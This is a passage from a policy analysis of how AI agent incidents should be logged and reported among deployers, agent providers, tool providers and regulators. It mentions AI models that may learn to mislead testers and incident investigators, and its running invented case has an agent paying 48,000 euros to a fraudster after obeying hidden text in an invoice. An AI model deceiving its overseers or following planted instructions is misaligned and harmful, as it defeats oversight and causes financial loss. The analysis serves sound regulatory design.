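In its comments to NTIA, the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, argued that regulators should focus on operators, the companies that deploy algorithms, because operators make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society. In the invoice case, the manufacturer chose to let the agent pay a new account without asking anyone. A stricter setting on the same agent would have prevented the loss.

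Reed and colleagues would also keep the deployer primarily responsible, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that official procedures should give more weight to deployers' practical knowledge.

Many deployers are small, though, and they have reasons to fear reporting. The manufacturer might have no one who can read a trace, and its report would reveal that it had let software move 48,000 euros unchecked. One report can also lead to several investigations. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank that discovers bias through monitoring required by a financial regulator. The bank could then face action under the AI Act, data protection law and financial rules at once. Blame can also fall unfairly within a company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the person who approves the last step is exposed instead of the designer of the component that caused the error.

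Some evidence suggests that deployers disclose less than providers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they had provided the AI system, 38% of those in which they had both provided and deployed it, and 24% of those in which they had only deployed it. This suggests that a reporting system that depends only on deployers would miss a lot. It doesn't show that deployers hide incidents, because the figures concern types of risk and a deployer may have relied on a general warning about defective products.

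A simple report would reduce both problems. The manufacturer could report that its agent sent 48,000 euros to the wrong account, and give the date, product name and transaction number. It would not have to explain the cause, which it can't know. Regulators can also give credit for self-reporting. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond to a breach. Deliberate ignorance is harder to deal with, but the principle from Barrett and colleagues helps, because a company that could easily have noticed a harm would still have the duty.

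The deployer should have a small part in logging. It can keep records of its own decisions, such as the agent's permissions, the clerk's approvals and the order behind the invoice. Asking every small company to build a logging system for software it bought would be expensive and would probably produce poor logs.

### Tool providers

The payment service is the last company to handle the action before it takes effect, and the agent provider can't edit its record. The service also has its own reasons to keep one. Chan points out that tool providers can study their logs to redesign their services and prevent abuse.

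These records are becoming more important as agents do more. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of usage. That analysis, *How are AI agents used?* (2026), estimated usage from downloads of publicly available tools. Software development accounted for 90% of those downloads, so the figures are better evidence about coding agents than about agents that pay bills.

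The main objection to giving tool providers this duty is that they may not know an agent acted. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Providers of business agents generally leave that disclosure to their customers. An agent can also bypass the interface that the tool provider built for software by using the website through an ordinary browser, as a person would.

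Payment companies are working on this problem. *Securing agentic commerce*, a post by Lohe and Allen on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, describes systems from Visa and Mastercard that help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Mastercard says each agent in its system has a unique identity and pays with a secure digital token that makes the transaction traceable. These companies are describing their own products, and the systems cover purchases from merchants, so they might not help with a bank transfer to a supplier.

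A tool provider can keep a useful log without recognising agents. It can record every large transfer or deletion, whoever requested it, and add the agent's identifier when there is one. Railway could record the deletion of PocketOS's database without knowing that a coding agent had sent the command.

A stricter rule would make tool providers refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Chan warns that if the most useful services accept only certified agents, people may have to use agents from a few large companies, which might log far too much. *Delegation Rights* warns that a platform could also shut out competitors' agents and claim it was for security. It proposes requiring platforms to accept valid credentials and record why they refused a request. Chan suggests limiting identifiers to tools with high-risk uses. A payment service or a database host would be a more sensible place to start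 than a recipe website.

Tool providers are much less suited to reporting. If the payment service had to report every transfer that might have been a mistake, the regulator would receive a flood of useless notices. A rule could reasonably require the service to report its own failures, or a group of payments to an account it knows is fraudulent.

### Three hard cases

So far, the tests favour having agent providers and tool providers keep the logs. They favour having deployers report individual harms, and having agent providers and model developers report faults and patterns. This division depends on the parties being separate companies that a regulator can identify, which isn't always the case.

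Suppose a student runs an agent and its open-weight model on a laptop, and the agent sends an online shop hundreds of false refund claims. The model developer receives no data about the claims. The student assembled the agent, so there is no separate agent provider, and under the AI Act a person who uses AI privately is not a deployer. The student alone would have to log and report their own misconduct.

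The shop can still record the claims, so there is still a case for tool providers to keep logs. As the victim, the shop also has a reason to complain, even if it doesn't know an agent was involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists users, auditors and researchers among the other outside sources that effective monitoring needs.

If the student rented computers to run thousands of agents, the cloud host might notice. Chan suggests that such hosts could ask large customers to prove that they log their agents' activity. This would not cover agents run on a single laptop, and it would give a few cloud companies even more power to watch what people do. Chan also suggests reducing the legal liability of people who follow good logging practices. That might persuade a careful hobbyist to keep logs, but not a fraudster.

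In another invented case, a factory's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. The factory wanted 1,000 valves, but the agents agree on 10,000. Each agent is in effect a tool for the other, and each provider has a full record of only its own side of the conversation.

In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that the law should require a log at every handoff between agents. The log would state which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. A common identity standard would make each agent traceable to its developer. Without such records, a court could not tell which company's agent caused the harm or divide the blame.

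This would work well in the valve case, because both providers would log the messages and an investigator could compare the two versions to see where the extra zero came from. Logging every handoff could be expensive if agents exchange thousands of messages, so a regulator might require full detail only for exchanges that lead to a consequential action.

Srinivasan also wants lawmakers to decide how to divide liability. One option is to presume, unless the evidence shows otherwise, that the company behind the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. That makes sense when one agent gives tasks to the others, but it doesn't help when two agents negotiate as equals, because there is no coordinating agent.

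Reid and colleagues suggest that the companies involved assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so nobody has to identify a single decisive actor afterwards. Companies that trade regularly could do this, but agents that meet for the first time on the internet may belong to companies with no prior agreement. The law would need a default rule for them. The simplest rule would require each deployer to report the harm it can see and name the other agent involved.

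If a tool provider such as the payment service is based in a country that won't cooperate with the manufacturer's regulator, the regulator may be unable to obtain its log, however good the log is. The AI Act also applies more easily to a foreign model developer than to a foreign payment service. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but a company that only runs a tool is neither kind of provider.

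Some countries have begun to supervise important suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to be candidates for designation. They also warn that foreign governments may object and that a supplier could face contradictory rules from many countries. A small payment service would probably not qualify.

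It seems more practical to require the companies within the regulator's reach to record both sides of their exchange with the foreign service. The agent provider would log the request it sent and the reply it received, including the transaction number. These records can't show what the service checked before it moved the money, but they preserve the amount, the account and the time. For high-risk actions, the regulator could also require deployers to restrict their agents to services that agree to keep records and provide them on request.

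### What contracts can and cannot do

An agreement to provide records is a contract term, and contracts have spread regulatory duties before. When a financial company in the UK outsources its computing, the Financial Conduct Authority requires it to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the supplier's work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the company, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, the rule encouraged suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers. It probably worked because every bank had to ask for the same things, and a supplier that refused would have lost all of them as customers.

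The manufacturer has no such rule to rely on. It can ask the agent provider to keep logs for a year and hand them over within two days of an incident, but the provider may decline. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about agents because the main risk, an unwanted action, is hard to predict.

Bargaining power then determines much of the result. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) describes a market in which a few well-resourced companies dominate the most advanced models. A product built around the quirks of one model can be costly to move to another, so even the agent provider may have to accept the developer's terms. Large business customers can still influence their suppliers, so a bank might get detailed logs from the same agent provider that gives the manufacturer only its standard contract.

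A stronger company could also use the contract to shift duties to a weaker one while keeping the information for itself. An agent provider's terms might make the manufacturer responsible for all logging and reporting, while the provider keeps the useful records on its own servers and deletes them after 30 days. Similarly, a large retailer could forbid a small agent provider to tell anyone about an incident without its permission.

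Lawmakers could prevent both outcomes by setting minimum terms that no contract can remove, such as a retention period, a right to the records of one's own agent and a right to contact the regulator. A regulator could also publish a list of the information customers should obtain. Reed and colleagues note that such guidance wouldn't bind suppliers but would make customers' requests harder to refuse. The AI Office's planned model terms might have a similar effect, although Gardhouse and colleagues doubt whether voluntary terms will produce enough cooperation.

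Above that minimum, contracts are a good way to settle details that a law would get wrong or that would soon be out of date, such as the log format and whom to call at night. But they do little to help outsiders. The supplier still waiting for its 48,000 euros has a contract with the manufacturer but not with the agent provider or the payment service, so it has no contractual right to see either company's log.

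## One reporter, a sequence or several

After deciding which companies must report, lawmakers must decide how the reports reach the regulator. They can require one company to file, have each company notify the next until one files, or have several file separately. For the invoice case, a combination of these looks best. The manufacturer would send a short notice to the agent provider and the regulator at the same time, and the provider would follow with a fuller report.

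### Three routes for one payment

EU law does not currently cover the invoice agent, but suppose a future law does. The agent sends the 48,000 euros to the wrong account on 1 May. On 1 June the supplier asks for its money and the manufacturer discovers the mistake. In the table, the deadlines for the sequence follow the EU's rules for high-risk AI, and the other deadlines are invented.

| | One named company | A sequence | Separate reports |
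|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The agent provider | The agent provider, after the manufacturer tells it | The manufacturer, the agent provider and the payment service |
| Input | A customer's complaint, if one comes, and the provider's logs | The manufacturer's notice and the provider's logs | Whatever each company knows |
| Steps | The provider investigates and files | The manufacturer tells the provider, which investigates and files | Each company files without waiting for the others |
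| Deadline | 15 days after the provider learns of the harm | 24 hours for the manufacturer, then 15 days for the provider | 72 hours after each company learns of the harm |
| Latest date for the first report | None, because the provider may never learn of the harm | 17 June | 4 June |
| Point of failure | Nobody has to tell the provider, and nobody else files if it stays silent | Either company can break the chain | The regulator may not see that the reports concern one payment |

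A single reporter gives the regulator one consistent account. But the manufacturer might try to recover the money through its bank and never mention the agent to the company that sold it.

The sequence fixes that by making the manufacturer report. It also lets the provider filter out false alarms, for instance if the clerk had typed the wrong account number. The drawback is that the provider decides what to pass on, and the report may be evidence against it.

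Separate reports are the fastest option and the hardest to suppress, but they can be confusing. The payment service might report a transfer to a suspicious account at 09:14, the manufacturer might report 48,000 euros missing, and the provider might report an agent that followed instructions in hidden text. Unless the reports share a transaction number, an official could easily count them as three incidents.

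### Telling the provider and the regulator together

The EU's sequence for high-risk AI requires the deployer to tell the provider first and then, as a safeguard, to tell the regulator too. *The Law of Stop* proposes that serious incidents be reported to the provider and the regulator at the same time.

The paper criticizes the AI Act for governing the companies' relations only as a chain of notifications. The Act fixes the order in which they hear about a problem but not the order in which they act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. The deployer also has trouble judging what it sees, because it monitors the system against the provider's instructions and can't inspect the model. Yet deployers such as banks, hospitals and airlines often encounter an AI failure before the provider does.

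Notifying the provider and the regulator together would save little time if everyone obeyed the present rule, since the Commission's draft guidance gives the deployer only 24 hours. The larger benefit is probably that the regulator would hear before the provider could persuade the deployer that nothing reportable had happened. The provider would still hear at once and could start on a fix, so it would lose nothing. The regulator would receive more false alarms, though a short first notice would limit the burden.

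An early notice is only useful if somebody acts on it, so *The Law of Stop* pairs the proposal with two others. If a deployer provided credible evidence that a system may need to be stopped, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. The Act currently sets a deadline for the company's corrective action but not for the regulator's decision. Deployers would also get access to the provider's records of how it tested the system. In the invoice case, the manufacturer could check whether the provider had tested the agent on invoices with hidden text.

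### The chance that a report arrives

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the reporting route can matter. Suppose 1,000 payments go astray, and any company required to report an incident or pass on the news does so 60% of the time.

With one named company, the regulator hears of 600 of the 1,000 incidents. With a sequence of two companies, both have to act, so the regulator hears of 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 360. If three companies file separately and independently, the probability that none of them reports an incident is 0.4³ = 0.064, so the probability of at least one report is 0.936.

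| Route | Incidents the regulator hears of | Reports it receives |
|---|---|---|
| One named company | 600 | 600 |
| Sequence of two companies | 360 | 360 |
| Manufacturer tells the provider and the regulator together; provider follows up | 600 | 960 |
| Three companies, independently | 936 | 1,800 |
| Three companies that all depend on the manufacturer noticing | About 700 | 1,800 |

When companies report separately, the regulator learns of the most incidents, but 864 of the 1,800 reports concern an incident it already knows about. It receives two or more reports for about 65% of incidents.

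The last line of the table drops the assumption that the companies report independently, which is doubtful in the invoice case. Suppose the manufacturer notices the harm 70% of the time and the other two companies learn of it only from the manufacturer. Once they all know, each reports with probability 6/7, so each company's overall rate is still 60%. The chance of at least one report is now 0.7 × (1 − (1/7)³), or about 0.70. Adding reporters could not raise it above 0.7, because every report depends on the manufacturer noticing the harm.

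Another reporter therefore adds most when it has its own way of finding out about a problem. The payment service might hear from a bank that the new account belongs to a fraudster, even if the manufacturer has noticed nothing. The model developer usually has no such source, so requiring it to report individual payments would mostly produce duplicate reports.

### When each company hopes another will report

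The calculation also assumed that one company's decision doesn't affect another's. If reporting is voluntary, a company may not report because it expects someone else to. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but each player does better if someone else volunteers. The paper connects this with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described in bystanders at emergencies.

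Let *b* be the benefit that each company gets if at least one of them reports, for example because the regulator warns the banks and the fraudster's account closes. Let *c* be the burden on a company that reports, such as staff time and bad publicity, with *c* smaller than *b*. A company that reports ends up with *b* − *c*, whatever the others do. If it stays silent, it gets *b* when at least one other company reports and nothing otherwise.

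Suppose *n* identical companies each stay silent with probability *q*. A silent company then gets *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium, silence and reporting must have the same average payoff, since otherwise every company would choose the better option. Setting the two payoffs equal gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, which Diekmann (1993) restates as *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The probability that nobody reports is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

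For illustration, say a report is worth 50,000 euros to each company and costs the reporter 10,000, so *c*/*b* = 0.2.

| Companies that could report | Chance that a given company reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A company that knew it was the only possible reporter would always report, because 50,000 euros is more than 10,000. In theory, every additional company makes silence more likely. The companies also gain nothing on average by waiting for each other, since each ends up with 40,000 euros, the same as if it reported every time.

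*The Law of Stop* describes a February 2026 accident in which an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Such cases seem unusual, though. The paper also cites a study of camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

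Laboratory evidence supports only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, tested groups of various sizes. As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But contrary to the prediction, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. A version of the model that adds some randomness to people's choices can explain this, since somebody in a large group is likely to volunteer anyway. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises the wider experimental literature in the same way. It therefore seems safe to expect each company to make less effort when others could report, but not to conclude that adding companies will cause more incidents to go unreported.

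The companies in the invoice case also differ from the players in the game. The manufacturer has lost 48,000 euros and has much more to gain than the model developer. The companies may not all know about the payment, and they can call each other. Diekmann found a definite answer about what a rational player should do only in a version of the game with free communication.

A legal duty can change the game in two ways. First, the law can name one reporter. The game also has equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers and the rest rely on it, but Diekmann points out that players usually can't reach these without coordination, which a named reporter provides. Second, the law can fine every company that doesn't report. Once the expected fine exceeds the 10,000 euros that a report costs, each company does better by reporting whatever the others do, which leads to duplicate reports.

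### What reporting does to the provider's incentives

A vendor that expects the regulator to hear about failures has more reason to prevent them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this with one AI vendor, one deployer and a regulator that can punish the vendor only if it has evidence. The vendor chooses how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer chooses how closely to monitor the product, and monitors less if switching vendors would be expensive.

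The model treats reporting as a separate source of evidence. Its *effective coverage*, ρ, is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. A second quantity, μ, measures how much exposure to enforcement a report creates. The vendor's level of prevention, *e*, is

*e* = [λF(*H* + Δ) + μρ] / *k*

up to the point where no harm remains. Here λF is the size of the penalty that depends on other evidence, *H* reflects the evidence from the vendor's own documentation and the deployer's monitoring, Δ is the strength of independent audits, and *k* is the cost of prevention. Because μ and ρ multiply each other, a report that nobody follows up has no effect, and neither does a severe penalty for incidents that never reach the regulator.

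The paper gives a worked example without incident reporting, in which a deployer that is locked in to its vendor and has no independent audits faces a 37% chance of harm. The chance would be 60% if the vendor did nothing. The next table adds reporting to this example, assuming a μ of 0.3 and using the coverage from the earlier calculation.

| Route | Effective coverage, ρ | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
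| No reporting | 0 | 37% |
| Sequence of two companies | 0.36 | 28% |
| One named company | 0.6 | 21% |
| Three companies, independently | 0.936 | 12% |

Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as illustrative rather than calibrated, and the model covers one vendor at one moment, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model is more useful as a reminder that ρ includes only reports the regulator can act on. If separate reports arrived for 93.6% of incidents but officials could act on only half of them, effective coverage would be 0.468, lower than with one dependable reporter.

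The model also treats coverage as fixed, which does not fit the invoice case. In the example, the deployer monitors about two-thirds less with three independent reporters than with no reporting, because the vendor's improvements leave less harm to look for. If the manufacturer is the company that notices bad payments, less monitoring would mean fewer reports and a smaller gain.

### Derivatives

Financial regulators have compared one-sided and two-sided reporting for years. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Under the EU regulation EMIR, both sides of the contract report it to databases called trade repositories, which try to pair and match the two reports. US rules require only one side to report most swaps, a common type of derivative. If one side is a dealer, the dealer normally reports.

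The EU system is very large. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, counts 13.8 billion events in the lives of these contracts, according to a factsheet in its *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026).

Getting usable data took time. When new reporting standards began in 2024, the repositories rejected about 20% of reports, according to ESMA's *Webinar 2024 Report on quality and use of data presentation* (2025). By February 2025 the rate was between 1% and 2.5%. Repositories reject reports that fail their checks, so these rates don't measure how often the two sides disagreed. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, puts discrepancies between the two sides' reports of individual trades at 33.91% when the standards began. Quality has since improved on most measures, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data*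 (2026), although matching problems persist in a related system for securities financing.

Two-sided reporting is also expensive. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) ranks it among the three main causes of reporting costs, and it is the largest cause for companies outside finance. Most of the burden comes from reconciliation, in which firms compare the two reports, find out why they differ and correct them.

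The report estimates that firms spend 1.0 to 4.2 billion euros a year on EMIR and two other reporting systems combined. It extrapolates this range from a small survey and gives no separate total for two-sided reporting. Merging the three systems might save 22% to 24% of the yearly cost, and firms would recover the cost of switching after three or four years.

Even so, ESMA rejected a complete move to one-sided reporting, because two independent reports let authorities check whether the data are consistent and find gaps. For trades between a financial firm and a company outside finance, it recommends a compromise in which the financial firm would report for both sides and be legally liable for the report. The other company would supply the details that the financial firm couldn't reasonably be expected to have, and would be responsible for their accuracy. This arrangement already exists for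 smaller non-financial companies.

The compromise would relieve many companies without affecting much of the data. Companies outside finance make up about 55% of those that must report but account for fewer than 10% of the reported trades. For trades between two financial firms, ESMA would set the principle that the more sophisticated side reports and leave the details to later rules. Both sides might still have to file some information themselves, partly because firms object to sharing their clients' personal data with each other.

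In the invoice case, the agent provider would file the report and be liable for it. The manufacturer would be responsible for the facts that only it has, such as the supplier's usual account. This sounds attractive for small deployers, but an agent provider that reports a misdirected payment may be admitting a mistake, unlike a bank that reports an ordinary derivative. The manufacturer should therefore keep the right to contact the regulator directly.

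The comparison with EMIR also fails in other ways. Both sides of a derivative know that they have made a contract, while a payment service may not know that an agent was involved. EMIR covers routine trades, so firms can automate their reporting, but an incident report requires somebody to decide that something went wrong. The proposed relief for non-financial companies would lose little information because they account for so few trades, but a similar exemption for small manufacturers could exclude the companies that notice most of the harm.

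One smaller finding applies better to AI agents. Both sides of a contract must report the name of the index on which it depends. Because the name is entered as free text, the two versions often differ for no important reason, and ESMA sees scope to leave it out of the matching. Reports about agents would probably be easier to match by transaction number, amount and time than by each company's description of events.

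Firms must also notify authorities of significant errors in their EMIR reports. They told ESMA that sending the notices was a minor burden, and that most of the work was constantly checking for possible errors, judging whether each was serious enough to report and documenting the decision, even when they sent nothing. If three companies each had to judge whether an agent's action was a serious incident, they would do that work three times. A simple trigger for the first notice, such as any wrong payment above a fixed amount, would avoid much of this work.

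### Medical devices

US rules for medical devices use both sequential and simultaneous reporting, depending on how bad the harm is. A hospital has ten working days to tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital normally tells only the manufacturer. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days.

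Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again, so the FDA learns about some near misses.

Congress made reporting mandatory for hospitals in 1990, after a system with fewer mandatory reporters had performed badly. Manufacturers had been required to report since 1984, but hospitals could choose whether to. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which carried out investigations for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious the problem, the less likely it was to reach the agency.

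This is the clearest evidence here that a regulator shouldn't rely only on a product's maker. However, it is old, and it measures how the earlier system failed without showing whether its replacement worked. Many of the unreported problems may also have been minor.

A hospital is also better equipped to report than most companies that use agents. Its clinical staff can recognise an injury, and it can keep the device for an investigator. The manufacturer in the invoice case may have no technical staff, and by June the agent provider may have changed the model and deleted the logs. The FDA's rules exempt doctors' offices from the reporting duty they place on hospitals, which might be a reasonable precedent for exempting the smallest deployers.

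The distinction between deaths and injuries could still be useful. A law on agents could require simultaneous notice for the most serious harms and let deployers report lesser ones through the provider. A company that lost 48,000 euros would then send only one short message, and the regulator would receive fewer minor complaints. But the provider would have to pass the complaints on, perhaps as a monthly list, or the regulator would not learn of the lesser harms.

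### Automated vehicles and share orders

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires manufacturers and operators to report separately on crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. It issued the order in 2021, and the version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious crashes.

NHTSA warns users of its data that more than one company may report the same crash, so the number of reports is not the number of crashes. It also warns that some manufacturers learn of crashes from data their cars send automatically, while others depend on customer complaints. A company with good monitoring can therefore look more dangerous than one that knows little about its cars.

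The same would happen with agents. If one provider logged every payment and another kept almost nothing, the careful provider would probably file more reports. A regulator that published totals without adjusting for this would punish good logging. But crashes are easier to report than bad payments, because they happen in a known place, leave damage and often bring the police. The company that builds an automated taxi may also run it, in which case it holds most of the evidence.

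Under the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered in 2012, brokers and exchanges send a central database records of their own part in each order for US shares and options. These are normally due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The database links the records so that regulators can follow an order from the customer's broker to the final trade. No firm has to know an order's full history, and nobody has to decide that something went wrong before the information arrives.

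That would suit the invoice case technically, since the agent provider and the payment service each hold part of the record. But the SEC supervises a closed group of registered firms that use common identifiers and synchronised clocks, and it can penalise those that send bad data. Agents work with hospitals, shops and websites that have no common regulator and often no common format. A central record of everything agents did would also reveal far more about people's lives than a record of share orders. Even for share orders, the SEC decided in 2025 that firms no longer had to submit customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

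A more modest version would use the linking method only after someone has reported an incident. The regulator could give the manufacturer's first notice a case number, which the agent provider and the payment service would put on their own reports. Each company could then add only what it knows. The regulator would have one file for the payment instead of three, and could see which company had not replied.

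## What regulators could receive besides company incident reports

A company files an incident report only if somebody there notices a problem and decides it is serious enough to report. A regulator could also inspect companies' logs, keep a register of agents, receive a feed of agents' actions, take reports from employees and outsiders, or use a body that pools reports from many companies. These sources would reveal some cases that company reports miss, but each has drawbacks and gaps.

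### Logs that investigators can open

In the simplest design, companies keep their own logs and send nothing until an investigator asks. In the invoice case, the investigator would request the agent provider's copy of the prompt, the model developer's record of the reasoning and the payment service's record of the transfer, then compare them. Companies would pay for storage and for staff to answer requests. The regulator would need a few people who can read a trace.

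Letting regulators request logs only when they investigate an event intrudes least on users, because officials see only the records of that event. But regulators must first hear of the event, and by then the model developer may have deleted its copy of the records. A power to order companies to preserve the relevant logs as soon as a first notice arrives would protect those that still exist.

Companies may cooperate more readily if the investigator cannot punish them. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory powers, and it lets outside parties take part. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research finding that this arrangement made its investigations more collaborative, partly because companies joined to get access to information. The agent provider in the invoice case might join a similar investigation,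 because it would otherwise learn little about what the payment service had checked.

The logs may be misleading. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a policy memo they wrote for New York State at the Citizens and Technology Lab. They argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can reward the model for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. This is another reason to compare an agent's records with those of the services it called.

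### A register of agents or a feed of their actions

A regulator could use a register to find out who is responsible for an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to car licence plates. It uses the term *identity binding* for verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only to authorised parties, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

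In the invoice case, the agent's software would send its registration number with the payment request. If a bank later warned that the new account belonged to a fraudster, the regulator could look up the agent provider and ask which other customers' agents had read the same invoice.

Registration should be cheap, but Chan and colleagues point out that agent identifiers are useful only if others recognise them, so thousands of tool providers would have to adapt their systems. A register also doesn't record what an agent did.

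Regulators could also receive a continuous feed, with companies sending a copy of every action of certain kinds, much as US brokers send records of share orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Suppose the feed covers every request by an agent to pay an account that its user has never paid before, and that one country has 200,000 such requests a year, 200 of them fraudulent. If the regulator's software catches 90% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises 180 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. Officials would still need the agent provider's log to find the hidden sentence that led the agent to make a fraudulent request.

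The strongest objection to a feed is that it puts people who have done nothing wrong under surveillance. A regulator could reduce this problem by limiting the feed to a few high-risk actions, leaving out the content of documents and replacing names with codes, but the amounts, times and accounts might still identify a business. Banks already look for suspicious payments, so a second copy of the data would probably add little in the invoice case. A feed seems easier to justify for dangerous actions that no supervised company already monitors.

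### Reports from outsiders, employees and agents

Chan and colleagues propose a system in which both AI agents and people could report incidents. It would have tools for collecting information and filing reports, filters to remove worthless reports, and methods for analysing and answering the rest at scale. They argue that the company running one agent may never see what that agent does to another. If one agent sends another a malicious prompt, for example, the agent that receives it is better placed to report it.

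Suppose the supplier in the invoice case uses an agent to chase unpaid bills. The manufacturer replies that it paid on 1 May and gives the account number. The supplier's agent finds that the account isn't the supplier's and sends the regulator a report with the date, the amount, the account and any identifier of the agent that paid. The regulator would then have the main facts even if the manufacturer and the agent provider both reported nothing.

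Outsiders' reports matter most when nobody upstream can monitor the agent. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary monitors an agent that someone runs locally, so the people and agents it deals with may be the only source of information about it. Matias and Zhang make a similar argument about open-weight models and want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

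Some evidence suggests that people catch incidents that automatic monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Victims can also disclose an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

However, victims often don't contact a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. A regulator that wants outsiders' reports could therefore require agent providers to pass on serious complaints. It could also offer one contact point, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which receives reports of pollution and railway accidents and sends them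 to the right agency. The supplier would then not have to know which authority deals with AI, payments or fraud.

Some channels for public reporting are coming. IRMI notes that the New York office that receives frontier developers' reports must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. These reports must meet the same very high threshold as developers' reports, so the missing payment would not qualify. In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a broader system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

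An open channel also attracts false reports. An agent can easily write a convincing complaint, and Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could flood regulators with complaints to distract them from real incidents. They suggest identity binding as one defence, and ask whether a reporting system could require proof that a real person is behind each report. A simpler first check would be to ask for a transaction number and look it up in the payment service's log. This would filter out complaints about invented payments, but not malicious complaints about real ones.

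Asking for names also discourages employees who fear for their jobs. The European Commission's AI Office has dealt with this by running separate channels, described in the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
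| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches of the AI Act that involve AI systems under the AI Office's supervision | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the Office supervises | Harmful practices and other breaches of the Act | Yes, if they wish |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build a system on another company's model | Suspected breaches by the model's developer, including failure to report serious incidents | No |

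The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened in November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, which an anonymous letter doesn't allow. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, legal protection for its users began only in August 2026.

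These channels would do little for the supplier waiting for 48,000 euros. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that the complaints tool mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The invoice agent fits neither category. With the supplier's consent, the AI Office could refer the complaint to a national authority, but the supplier would still have to allege a breach of the Act, and losing the money is not itself a breach. Because of the same limits on scope, an employee of the agent provider who knew about the missing filter would probably not qualify for the whistleblower tool, while an employee of the model developer would.

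### A body that pools reports

Some harms appear only when someone compares records from several companies, as with the three recruitment agents. The Tech Policy Press article on the EU's draft guidance, by Fernández Ashman and colleagues, gives the example of Germany's fuel market, where prices rose after sellers' pricing algorithms began reacting to each other, although nobody had explicitly coordinated them.

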